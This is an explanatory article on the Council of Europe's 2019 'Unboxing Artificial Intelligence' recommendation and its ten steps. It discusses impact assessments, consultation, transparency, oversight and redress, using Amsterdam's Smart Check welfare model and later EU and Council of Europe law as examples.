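# The ten steps of the Council of Europe recommendation "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence"

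## What is the Recommendation, and whom does it address?

*Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights* gives European governments guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI). Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published it on 14 May 2019 as a Recommendation, which governments are free to decline. It covers ten areas of action, from the checks public authorities should make before using an AI system to public education about AI, and includes a checklist in an annex. In the press release, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), Mijatović warned that public authorities were increasingly using AI to evaluate people's personality or skills and to allocate resources. She called the balance between technological development and human rights "an urgent matter".

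### The Council of Europe and its Commissioner

The Council of Europe is an international organisation based in Strasbourg, which European states founded in 1949 to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU) and from the European Council, which is an EU institution. People often confuse these bodies, so the Council of Europe has a web page, *Do not get confused*, that distinguishes them. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including every EU member and non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. It had 47 in 2019, before it expelled Russia in 2022.

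All member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty that protects civil and political rights such as the right to respect for private life. The European Court of Human Rights has the final say on what the treaty means, and its judgments bind the states concerned.

The Commissioner has no such power. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments take decisions, created the office on 7 May 1999 by adopting Resolution (99) 50. The Commissioner is a "non-judicial institution" whose role is to promote human rights, advise on protecting them and identify shortcomings in the law and practice of member states (Council of Europe, 1999). The Commissioner works independently and may not take up individual complaints. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of the national parliaments, elects the Commissioner from a list of three candidates for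 a single six-year term.

The Commissioner may contact governments directly and issue recommendations, opinions and reports, and states must supply requested information "in good time". The Council of Europe also lists a right to intervene as a third party in cases before the Court. Beyond that, the Commissioner has to persuade governments and cannot forbid them from doing anything. When Mijatović's successor, Michael O'Flaherty, wanted to stop governments from loosening AI rules in March 2026, he published a report on a consultation with civil society groups and, as the Council of Europe announced, warned that "simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards".

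Under the 1999 resolution, the Commissioner's gathering of information "shall not give rise to any general reporting system" for member states. Governments have therefore not had to file regular reports to the Commissioner on what they did with the Recommendation, which leaves only fragmentary evidence of its effect.

### What "non-binding" means here

The Recommendation is not legally binding, so nobody can sue over it or impose a fine. It also carries less political weight than some other Council of Europe recommendations, because the Commissioner alone issued it, in 2019. Recommendations from the Committee of Ministers do not bind states either, but the governments themselves adopt them. *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that the Committee adopted one in September 2026 on helping people of all ages to understand AI.

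Unlike the Recommendation, the treaties it rests on are legally binding. If a police force uses an AI system in a way that intrudes on someone's private life, that person cannot enforce the Recommendation, but they can invoke the ECHR before the national courts and, if those fail them, in Strasbourg. The *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council of Europe guide for officials, states that member states must bring their rules on AI into line with the ECHR and with the European Social Charter, the organisation's treaty on social and economic rights. This applies even to states that have not joined the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, which had 21 signatories in June 2026 by the organisation's own count.

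Each step can combine a duty that states already have, such as protecting private life, with a particular means of fulfilling it, such as a formal impact assessment with a published result. The two differ greatly in legal force. The ECHR has no article on AI impact assessments, and it leaves states some room to choose their own methods. A court might still find that a state had failed to protect a right because it took no such precaution, but the obligation would then come from the treaty and the judgment. At most, the Recommendation would have described a sensible precaution to the government in advance.

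### From a comment in 2018 to a review in 2023

Mijatović took office on 1 April 2018 and on 3 July published a Human Rights Comment, a short opinion piece, titled *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. Her examples included software that had wrongly denied people healthcare and disability benefits, and studies in which Google was more likely to show adverts for highly paid jobs to men than to women. She wanted governments to start from existing standards, make sure companies upheld human rights, and invest in "AI literacy". She ended by calling for "strict regulations", without which AI might become "a modern Frankenstein's monster".

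The Commissioner's July 2018 comment already outlines much of the Recommendation, including its concern with privacy, equality, free expression and assembly. It does not include the first two steps, impact assessments and public consultations, so between July 2018 and May 2019 the Commissioner moved from naming rights at risk towards procedures that an authority could follow.

The existing standards she had in mind in 2018 were mostly the Council of Europe's own. They included the Court's case law on surveillance and private life, the data protection convention modernised that year, and recommendations on business and human rights and on internet intermediaries (companies such as search engines and social networks). The Recommendation builds on this work and on that of other international organisations. Two outside lawyers, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, helped to draft it. Jansen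 Reventlow was an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre.

In May 2023 Mijatović published a follow-up, the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), assessing how states had acted on the 2019 text. The 2023 review concluded that member states had acted on some of the key areas but that "the overall approach has not been consistent". To prepare it, she exchanged views in March 2023 with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures (NHRSs).

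NHRSs are public bodies that watch over rights within a country. The term covers national human rights institutions, which have a broad mandate to promote and protect human rights; equality bodies, which deal with discrimination; and ombudsman institutions, which look into complaints about public administration. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, for example, has produced a toolbox for assessing how digital activities affect human rights. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took a bank to a tribunal over automated loan decisions, and the tribunal found discrimination. The Commissioner's 1999 mandate includes helping ombudsmen and similar institutions, which partly explains why NHRSs appear so often in both texts.

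The 2023 review is the fullest account of what governments did with the Recommendation, but it has limits as evidence. It collects national examples and unattributed remarks from the March meeting, and has no country-by-country scores. The office that wrote the Recommendation also judged its uptake, with help from the same two lawyers. The people consulted at the March meeting ran NHRSs, and the review repeatedly concludes that NHRSs should have a larger role. These limits don't make the examples wrong, but they make the review a better guide to what states had and had not done than to whether the ten steps were the right ones.

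### What counts as an AI system

The Commissioner's Recommendation defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives, using input from machines or people. The system does not have to learn, since its model may be built by hand rather than derived from data by a computer.

A Polish case shows how far the Recommendation reaches. The Council of Europe included it in the 2023 review, among cases on the human rights impacts of AI systems. Polish courts use a program called the System of Random Allocation of Cases to assign cases to judges, and in 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that its algorithm was open to disclosure under freedom of information law. The program makes decisions for a set objective, though it is far from what most people picture as AI. Those decisions touch on human rights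 because a litigant's confidence in a fair hearing depends partly on nobody having picked the judge.

Later instruments define AI more narrowly. Under the Framework Convention, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's handbook contrasts such systems with simpler software that runs only on rules written by people, and a program that draws judges by fixed rules would probably count as simpler software. The EU AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, which came into force on 1 August 2024 according to Euronews (2024), takes its definition from the same source as the Convention. A tool can therefore fall under the Recommendation and outside both later instruments. A wide definition does little harm in a text without sanctions, because the worst result is that an official takes unneeded care over a simple program.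 Legislators who attach fines to a definition have more reason to be careful about exactly what it covers.

The Recommendation also covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, from planning, design, data collection and model building through verification and validation to deployment, operation, monitoring and retirement. It includes the early stages because harm can start well before anyone uses the system, for instance when a developer trains it on records that reflect past discrimination. The 2026 handbook has a similar list and adds that the activities need not happen in order, and may begin again when someone substantially changes the system or its intended use.

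### Who has to act

The Recommendation formally addresses only the member states. They are the parties to the human rights treaties, and a Commissioner who advises states has no authority over a software company. The Recommendation reaches others through these states, which can direct their own public authorities and legislate for AI actors, its term for companies and others that create, own, make, manage or provide AI systems. States can also set up oversight bodies and give courts the powers they need to hear complaints.

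If a city wants to use software to select welfare claims for closer inspection, the ten steps say the state should have a law that obliges the city to assess the risks to human rights first. The city would carry out the assessment and tell residents that it uses the system. The supplier would have to provide enough information for a meaningful assessment, an independent body would check the result, and a claimant who lost money through an error could go to court. The Recommendation covers each of these parties, but few of them have a new obligation unless the national parliament acts.

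The principles are also meant to concern anyone who significantly influences the development, implementation or effects of an AI system, directly or indirectly. This could include a consultancy that designs the scoring rules for the city's software but does not own or sell the product. For such people the text is a standard of good conduct, and states decide whether to make it more than that.

Under a further clause, private-sector AI should meet the same standards as public-sector AI where there is "any intention to work with public bodies" and public services. Because intention is enough, the standards would apply before any contract exists. This makes sense for the welfare software. By the time a city signs a contract, the supplier has already chosen the data and built the model, so a rule that applied only from signing would miss most of the lifecycle.

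The clause is harder to apply to a company that sells one general product to everybody, such as a developer of a large language model, which may hope for government customers alongside millions of private ones. Read literally, "any intention" would bring the whole model under public-sector standards, including versions that no authority uses. A narrower reading would limit the clause to products that a company develops with public services in mind. The literal reading fits the wording better, but a legislator turning the clause into law would have to decide how to prove an intention, and whether a company could avoid those standards by declaring that it had none.

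### How to read a step

Each step has two parts. The main text explains what states should do and sometimes why. The annexed checklist, which has 25 do's and 18 don'ts in all, turns the step into short instructions for officials to work through.

The verbs in the main text vary in strength, from "must" through "should" to "encouraged to consider". Because the whole text is advice, even "must" has no legal force of its own. Where a treaty such as the ECHR already imposes the duty, "must" describes existing law. Elsewhere it shows how strongly the Commissioner felt. "Should" marks an ordinary recommendation. A state that is "encouraged to consider" a measure follows the advice by seriously considering it, even if it then decides against it.

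The table lists the steps in order. The Recommendation formally addresses every step to member states, so the third column instead shows who would mainly have to do the work. The last column gives the matching chapter of the 2023 review.

| Step | Area of action | Main addressee in practice | Chapter in the 2023 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human rights impact assessment | Public authorities | 1 |
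| 2 | Public consultations | Public authorities | 4 |
| 3 | Human rights standards in the private sector | Member states, as regulators of AI actors | 2 |
| 4 | Information and transparency | Public authorities | 3 |
| 5 | Independent oversight | Member states and oversight bodies | 6 |
| 6 | Non-discrimination and equality | Member states and public authorities | None |
| 7 | Data protection and privacy | Member states and those who process personal data | None |
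| 8 | Freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, and the right to work | Member states | None |
| 9 | Access to remedies | Member states, courts and complaints bodies | 7 |
| 10 | Promotion of AI literacy | Member states | 5 |

The 2023 review has no separate chapter on the three steps about particular rights. Its other chapters often discuss discrimination and privacy, but evidence of what states did on these three steps has to come largely from court rulings and later legislation.

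The main text and the checklist in the annex do not always match. Some points appear in only one of them, and a demand can be firmer in one than in the other. An official who reads only one may therefore miss part of what the Commissioner recommends.

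## What must public authorities assess, ask, disclose and teach when they use AI?

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 10 cover what public bodies should do themselves. Step 1, on human rights impact assessments (HRIAs), has the most detailed procedure.

### Step 1: assessing a system

Member states should pass laws that require public authorities to carry out human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) on the AI systems they buy, develop or use. Authorities already make similar assessments, for example of new regulations or risky uses of personal data.

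The authority starts with a self-assessment of what the system is for, how widely it will run and which rights it could affect. For a new system, it has to do this before buying or developing anything, while the idea is still easy to drop. It also has to assess systems already in use.

An independent oversight body, or an outside researcher or auditor with the right expertise, then reviews the system. Authorities should consider asking an NHRS to do this. Both the self-assessment and the outside review should cover the software, how officials collect the data and interpret the results, and whether people keep meaningful control of the system throughout its lifecycle. For example, even a fairly accurate fraud model can do serious harm if staff treat every warning as proof of fraud.

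The authority publishes the HRIA, including the outside reviewer's findings, and repeats the exercise at each new phase of the lifecycle. What it does next depends on the findings:

- If there is a real risk of a human rights violation, the HRIA must set out how the authority will prevent or reduce it.
- If the system is already in use, the authority should suspend it until those measures are in place.
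- If nothing can meaningfully reduce the risk, no public authority should use the system.
- If a violation has already happened, the authority must remedy it immediately and act to prevent another.

Authorities should also refuse to buy from a supplier that will not waive confidentiality or trade secrecy where these obstruct the HRIA or its publication. The Council of Europe's 2023 review repeats this rule and extends it to using such systems. An authority has the most leverage before it signs the contract, but a small town may have little even then. This is one reason to put the rule in national law, so that a supplier can't avoid it by finding a less demanding customer.

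### Smart Check, a test of the rules

Amsterdam came close to following step 1 with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on personal data that it could not legally share. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review and two partner newsrooms.

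Caseworkers in Amsterdam normally decide which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could reproduce any prejudice in the caseworkers' decisions.

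*Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, reports that the city carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Deloitte seems closest to the outside reviewer in step 1, though a consultancy working for the city is less independent than an oversight body. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. This human control guarded against automatic refusals, but an applicant could still be investigated needlessly.

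The city then had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis, compares several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
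| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. If applications from one group need investigating more often than those from another, a model that makes mistakes generally can't treat both groups equally on all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone has to choose a measure before an HRIA can find a "real risk" of discrimination, and the Recommendation gives no guidance on how to choose.

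Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, by the city's chosen measure. The city responded by changing the weight of each past case in training. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, for instance, it gave those with a Western nationality more weight and the others less. Most of the gap disappeared when the city tested the change on past applications. Step 1 requires this kind of mitigation. The city then ran a live pilot in 2023.

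In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the right ones. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. In November 2023 the responsible city official ended the project.

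Under the Commissioner's rules, the city had to at least suspend Smart Check after the pilot results. The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement, which the rules would have allowed as long as the model was not used on real applicants. By abandoning Smart Check, the city went further than the rules required, unless it believed that nothing could fix the bias. It is less clear whether the last rule, on remedying violations, applied. A 22% gap is evidence of a risk, but unlawful discrimination also depends on whether the authority can justify the difference.

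The case supports repeating assessments, because the model would have passed a single one done before the pilot. It also shows a gap in step 1, under which an HRIA can stop a biased AI system but the authority doesn't have to examine the human process that replaces it. The city's own analysis had found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city went back to relying on those caseworkers after the pilot.

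Publication was the weakest part. The Algorithm Register links to the data protection assessment but not to the human rights assessment. More than two years after the pilot, the register's entry for Smart Check marks it as out of use but still lists more equal treatment as an advantage and omits the results that contradicted this.

### How far HRIAs have become law

According to the Council of Europe's 2023 review, in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to make human rights impact assessments mandatory, for public institutions that use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. One source it cites is a motion in the Dutch parliament, which can put pressure on the government but is not a statute and does not by itself create a legal duty. In other countries, the review found mostly voluntary schemes for companies, or assessments that covered only certain industries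 or rights. A 2022 Swedish study found that government agencies knew AI could discriminate but did not systematically consider this when they analysed risks.

The EU AI Act has a binding counterpart, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, though not for critical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 6* by the law firm Freshfields. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must also do so. A system like Smart Check would probably be covered, since the high-risk list includes tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits.

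Article 27 is narrower than step 1. The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page requires the assessment before deployment, which may be long after the authority has bought the system. It does not require outside review. The results go to a national supervisor, and public authorities enter only a summary in an EU database.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

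The amendments also let an authority refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where that already meets a requirement of Article 27, which could avoid duplication. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that some authorities may point to the data protection assessment and skip the other requirements. That would have been a real loss in Amsterdam, where the main question was who would be investigated needlessly. An authority can handle personal data carefully and still investigate the wrong people.

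### Step 2: asking the people affected

Authorities should buy AI systems through an open process and consult the public at least twice, during procurement and during the HRIA. They should publish relevant information beforehand so that people can give informed comments. The consultations should include companies, academics, civil society and representatives of the groups the system will affect.

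By 2023 many states had consulted the public about AI in general. Ireland did so for its national strategy, and Spain held two rounds of consultation on a charter of digital rights. The Council of Europe's review found no member state that appeared to have consulted the public on buying or deploying a specific system, the subject of step 2, but it found that British procurement guidelines called for public consultations.

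Amsterdam's consultation partly met the recommendation. From autumn 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center, the committee got the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 the committee nevertheless called for an end to the project, but the city went ahead with it. The committee had written that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was "disproportionate".

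Step 2 does not forbid this, because it requires an authority to consult people but not to get their consent. Still, a bias test couldn't resolve the committee's objection. Even an unbiased model might be too intrusive for a problem of that size, and human rights law requires interference with a right to be proportionate. A good HRIA would have included the objection and a response to it.

The answers an authority gets also depend on which members of the public it asks. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for accuracy. A general survey of residents could therefore have given Amsterdam a misleadingly favourable picture.

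### Step 4: telling people and opening systems to scrutiny

Whenever an AI system plays a part in a decision that meaningfully affects someone's human rights, the authority must make this public in clear terms, and those affected must be able to understand how the decision was reached and checked. An authority that relies solely or significantly on AI output should promptly tell the person concerned. If people deal directly with an AI system when using a public service, the authority must tell them so and let them know they can ask for a human professional.

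In addition, the authority can either disclose information about the whole system, including its effects on human rights, or submit the system to a thorough, independent audit. Either option should allow a meaningful assessment. Most of these duties are missing from the checklist for step 4.

Public registers have been the most visible response. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched theirs in September 2020, and other Dutch cities followed. In 2021 the Dutch parliament called for a national register, and the United Kingdom adopted a transparency standard for algorithms in the public sector. Greece has also legislated for registers. The Council of Europe's review welcomed these efforts but called on authorities to explain why they had chosen automation and how many errors they expected. The Smart Check entry covers the reasons in detail but includes no error rates. A register also doesn't replace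 individual notice, because few welfare applicants will think to search one before applying.

When an authority does not want to publish information, people can also request it under freedom of information law, as in the Polish case about assigning judges. The review recommends that people should not have to justify their requests.

The strictest requirement in step 4 is that authorities should not use AI systems that are too complex for human review and scrutiny. Smart Check would have met this requirement because its type of model lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. Large language models are much harder to review because they produce each word through calculations involving billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of the process. A model can write out reasons for its answer, but these may not match the calculation that produced it.

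If "scrutiny" means tracing a result through the system's internal workings, the ban would keep today's large models out of decisions that affect rights. A looser reading would let reviewers judge a system by its behaviour, such as by running thousands of test cases and comparing errors across groups. Amsterdam's experience partly supports the looser reading, because the city found the bias by comparing outcomes, and the model's transparent design had not prevented it.

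Such tests assess groups, but a person who has lost a benefit needs to know the reason in their own case. The looser reading therefore works for a model that helps an official search the rules or draft a letter. If the model's output largely settles the claim, the authority should use it only where an official can justify the decision without relying on it. Otherwise the authority can't meet its separate duty to let people understand how it decided.

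### Step 10: teaching officials and the public

The Commissioner wants knowledge of AI to spread through government institutions, oversight bodies, NHRSs, the courts, law enforcement and the general public. People who develop or apply AI systems need to understand how those systems affect human rights. States should invest in educating everyone else, including in schools, and make a particular effort to reach marginalised groups. The teaching should cover how AI works and how it can help or harm human rights.

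In the main text, member states "should consider" setting up a body within government to advise on AI, but the corresponding item in the annexed checklist is firmer and begins "DO establish". The main text is the safer guide to what the Commissioner recommended, since the checklist only condenses it.

By 2023, the Netherlands had a free online course on AI and ethics, and Ireland offered its civil servants a certificate in AI. But the Council of Europe's review found that courses mostly taught general principles and left out human rights law. This is a practical problem for step 1, because an official who has learned that AI should be "fair" may still not know that an interference with private life needs a legal basis, or how to judge whether it is proportionate. The Council of Europe had developed a course on AI and discrimination for NHRSs and offered it in the United Kingdom and France.

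EU law now covers part of step 10. From February 2025, the EU AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to make their best efforts to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the July 2026 amendments, they need only "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. EDRi counts the literacy requirement among the safeguards that the amendments weakened.

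Even the original duty covered only staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf. The amended Act requires the European Commission and EU governments to support these organisations' efforts, but gives welfare applicants no right to learn about AI.

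## What must states demand of companies, who checks, and how does a victim get redress?

Amsterdam designed Smart Check itself, but many authorities buy AI systems from companies. Banks, employers and online platforms also run their own. Step 3 covers what states should demand of these companies, step 5 covers the bodies that check both companies and authorities, and step 9 covers what people can do once an AI system has harmed them.

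### Step 3: companies and human rights

The ECHR binds states, so nobody can take a company to the Court in Strasbourg, but the treaty still affects companies indirectly. Article 1 requires states to secure the ECHR's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, and the Court has long held that this can include protecting people from one another. Lawyers call such duties positive obligations because they require the state to act, not just to refrain from doing harm.

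In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), for example, a private company read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for using the account privately. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but the Strasbourg Court found that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. A state that lets employers monitor staff with AI without giving them a real way to challenge it could lose a case for similar reasons.

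The duty to protect people from AI actors is therefore already law, and step 3 sets it out for member states. For the method, the Commissioner relied mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 non-binding principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

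A company meets its responsibility largely through human rights due diligence. It assesses the harm it causes or might cause, acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked and tells outsiders what it has done. It also has to consider harm that its business partners do with its products.

The Guiding Principles sum this up as "know and show". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to know whether the rankings disadvantage women or disabled people, so it would have to test the rankings and find out how employers use them. It would then have to show its work by publishing enough information, beyond a statement of values, for a regulator or a rejected applicant to judge that work.

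Step 3's checklist adds an audit of liability law, the rules on who pays for damage. This is useful because a company can carry out due diligence conscientiously and still cause harm. The victim may then have to prove who was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when one company supplied the data, another built the model and a third used it.

By May 2023, 21 of the 46 member states had prepared national action plans on business and human rights, in which governments explain how they will apply the Guiding Principles. The Council of Europe's 2023 review found that few of these plans explicitly addressed risks from AI. Norway's mentioned tighter export licensing for military and surveillance technology. Luxembourg's covered AI but appeared to rely on data protection law to deal with it.

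This is only a rough measure of what governments had done. Norway's plan dates from 2015 and Italy's from 2016, so neither could be a response to the Recommendation. A plan also doesn't oblige companies to do anything until parliament or a regulator acts on it.

Mijatović suspected that some governments were waiting for the EU AI Act and the Framework Convention, both still under negotiation. She reminded them that they already had to protect people from abuses by companies. She was also wary of AI companies' calls for regulation, which played down human rights and seemed partly an attempt to shape the rules. She thought governments should consult the industry without giving it undue influence.

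### How the Framework Convention covers companies

The Framework Convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the Council of Europe explains, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take other measures that serve the treaty's purpose.

Three signatories have made declarations about this choice, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database:

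- **Norway** will apply the principles and obligations to the activities of private actors.
- **The EU** will also apply them, but by implementing the EU AI Act. It adds that other EU laws may contribute.
- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures".

Norway's commitment is the broadest because it is not tied to any particular statute. The EU's will depend heavily on the AI Act, which is strictest for high-risk systems and imposes few or no duties on many other uses. Ukraine has left the content of its measures almost entirely open. It could still adopt strict rules, but Ukrainian citizens can learn little from its declaration about what to expect from a company.

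The treaty is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, 15 of them Council of Europe member states. The EU's 27 members have not signed separately because the EU acts for them. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

*Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states. There was no sign of a second ratification by early December 2026. Once the treaty is in force, representatives of the parties will review how well the parties are carrying it out, so governments will largely be checking one another.

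### Step 5: independent oversight

Within each country, member states should pass laws that set up independent oversight of AI in both the public and the private sector. They can divide the work among regulators, courts, parliamentary committees and complaints bodies, as long as these cooperate. Under step 5, oversight bodies should:

- be independent of the authorities and companies they check, with enough money and expertise from several fields;
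- investigate on their own initiative and handle complaints from people affected;
- receive all the information they need from authorities and companies, including regular reports;
- have the power to intervene when they find a human rights violation or the risk of one;
- report regularly to parliament and the public, and make decisions that people can appeal.

Authorities and companies should also have to carry out an oversight body's recommendations. A typical ombudsman has much less power, and after investigating a complaint has to persuade the authority to put things right. A government that gave AI oversight to its ombudsman without changing the law would probably fall short of step 5.

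In 2023 Mijatović specified that oversight bodies should have access to datasets and source code, even where companies regard them as trade secrets. They should also be able to halt the use of a system, have datasets deleted, and have a system destroyed if it was built through unlawful data processing. A fine alone may not be enough then, because the company could pay it and keep a model that still benefits from the unlawfully processed data.

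The 2023 text is more cautious about when supervisory authorities can act. It lets them suspend a system "in case of established human rights violations", whereas in 2019 a risk was enough for them to intervene. If a regulator had to establish a violation first, people could be exposed to a harmful system for years during the investigation. Stopping a system because of a risk may turn out to be a mistake, but a company can appeal and switch the system back on. The 2019 version therefore seems better, provided that appeals are quick.

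Few states had set up anything like this by 2023. Spain was preparing an agency to supervise AI. France had a pilot committee on digital ethics, and Finland had an AI ethics committee. Mijatović objected that such committees often worked from ethical principles without reference to human rights law.

Other governments looked to their data protection authorities, the regulators that enforce privacy law. Mijatović acknowledged that these had strong mandates and could impose fines, but she gave several reasons for not leaving AI to them:

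- They rarely have the technical expertise, the broad knowledge of human rights or the legal mandate to deal with violations of other rights.
- Some AI systems threaten human rights without processing personal data. A program that assigns police patrols to neighbourhoods using only area-level crime figures might be an example.
- Governments that relied on data protection authorities had come to see AI too much as a data protection issue.

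There is also a good case for using data protection authorities. They already have investigators, legal powers and, in the EU, guaranteed independence, while a new agency may take years to become effective. Most AI systems that make decisions about individuals process personal data. The Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, so its work extended beyond privacy in the narrow sense. The EU AI Act generally lets governments choose who supervises AI systems, but it names data protection authorities for high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

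But existing authorities can be slow. The campaign group noyb reported that national authorities had left its complaints against several large platforms undecided for more than three years.

Mijatović accepted that states might use an existing institution, or several that work together, instead of creating a new agency, if these had the right powers and enough resources. A data protection authority could therefore take on the task if parliament widened its mandate to all human rights and required it to work with the equality body and other NHRSs. If parliament gave it more work without these changes, her objections would still apply.

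### Step 9: responsibility, evidence and redress

Under step 9, a person or a legal entity, such as a company or a public authority, must always answer for a human rights violation involving AI, even if no human directly ordered the measure that caused it. States must also make clear who is responsible at each phase of an AI system's lifecycle. Suppose a city's software wrongly stops someone's benefits because the supplier trained it on faulty records. The city may blame the supplier, which may in turn blame how the city used the software. With clear rules, the claimant would know whom to sue, and the city and the supplier could argue afterwards about who pays.

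Anyone who claims to be a victim should have access to an effective remedy, including prompt and adequate compensation. So should people who only suspect that someone secretly used AI in a decision about them. The organisation they are complaining about usually holds the evidence they need, so states must give them access to relevant information, such as training and testing data, an understandable account of how the system reached its result, and details of how staff acted on that result.

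A court in Bologna lacked much of this information in 2020, when trade unions sued the food-delivery company Deliveroo. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, describes how the company's algorithm decided which riders had priority in booking delivery slots. Riders lost priority if they cancelled late or didn't turn up, whatever the reason, including a strike or illness. The court held that this was indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage.

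According to the Council of Europe, the court criticised Deliveroo for not disclosing the algorithm's operating rules or how it calculated each rider's statistics, which prevented closer examination. The unions still won, partly because people could see the rule's effect from outside. Italian discrimination law also helped them, because once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove there was none. Secrecy can therefore count against the company.

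Other claimants may not have enough facts to shift the burden of proof, such as a rider who suspects that the algorithm gives lower scores to people with foreign names. In cases that don't involve discrimination, the burden often stays with the claimant, which may benefit a company that keeps its system secret.

The 2019 Recommendation requires states to ensure that people who challenge a measure don't face a higher standard of proof than those responsible for it. In 2023 Mijatović went further and recommended that new AI laws reverse the burden of proof in discrimination complaints, as existing discrimination law often does. She also wanted states to consider collective redress, which lets many people bring a claim together. An AI system can affect thousands of people, each of whom may have lost too little to sue alone. The Bologna case shows the advantage of collective claims, since unions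 have more money than a single rider and less to fear from the company.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed broader rules on evidence in an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

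A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and also lets courts order disclosure. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a breach of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so it would not have helped the riders in Bologna. An audit of liability law like the one in the checklist for step 3 ought to reveal this gap.

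### How much human control is enough?

The main text of step 9 requires AI systems to "always remain under human control", even when they can make decisions without specific human intervention. The checklist is weaker and only rules out systems that are "wholly outside" human control. A program that suspends benefits automatically would pass the checklist if a manager looked at the totals once a month and could switch it off. But it would be hard to defend under the main text, because the manager would usually notice a mistake only after someone had gone weeks without money.

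A reasonable reading of the main text is that people must set limits for an AI system, monitor it and be able to stop it before it does serious harm. The text can't mean that a human has to approve everything the system does, because it allows for some systems that decide independently.

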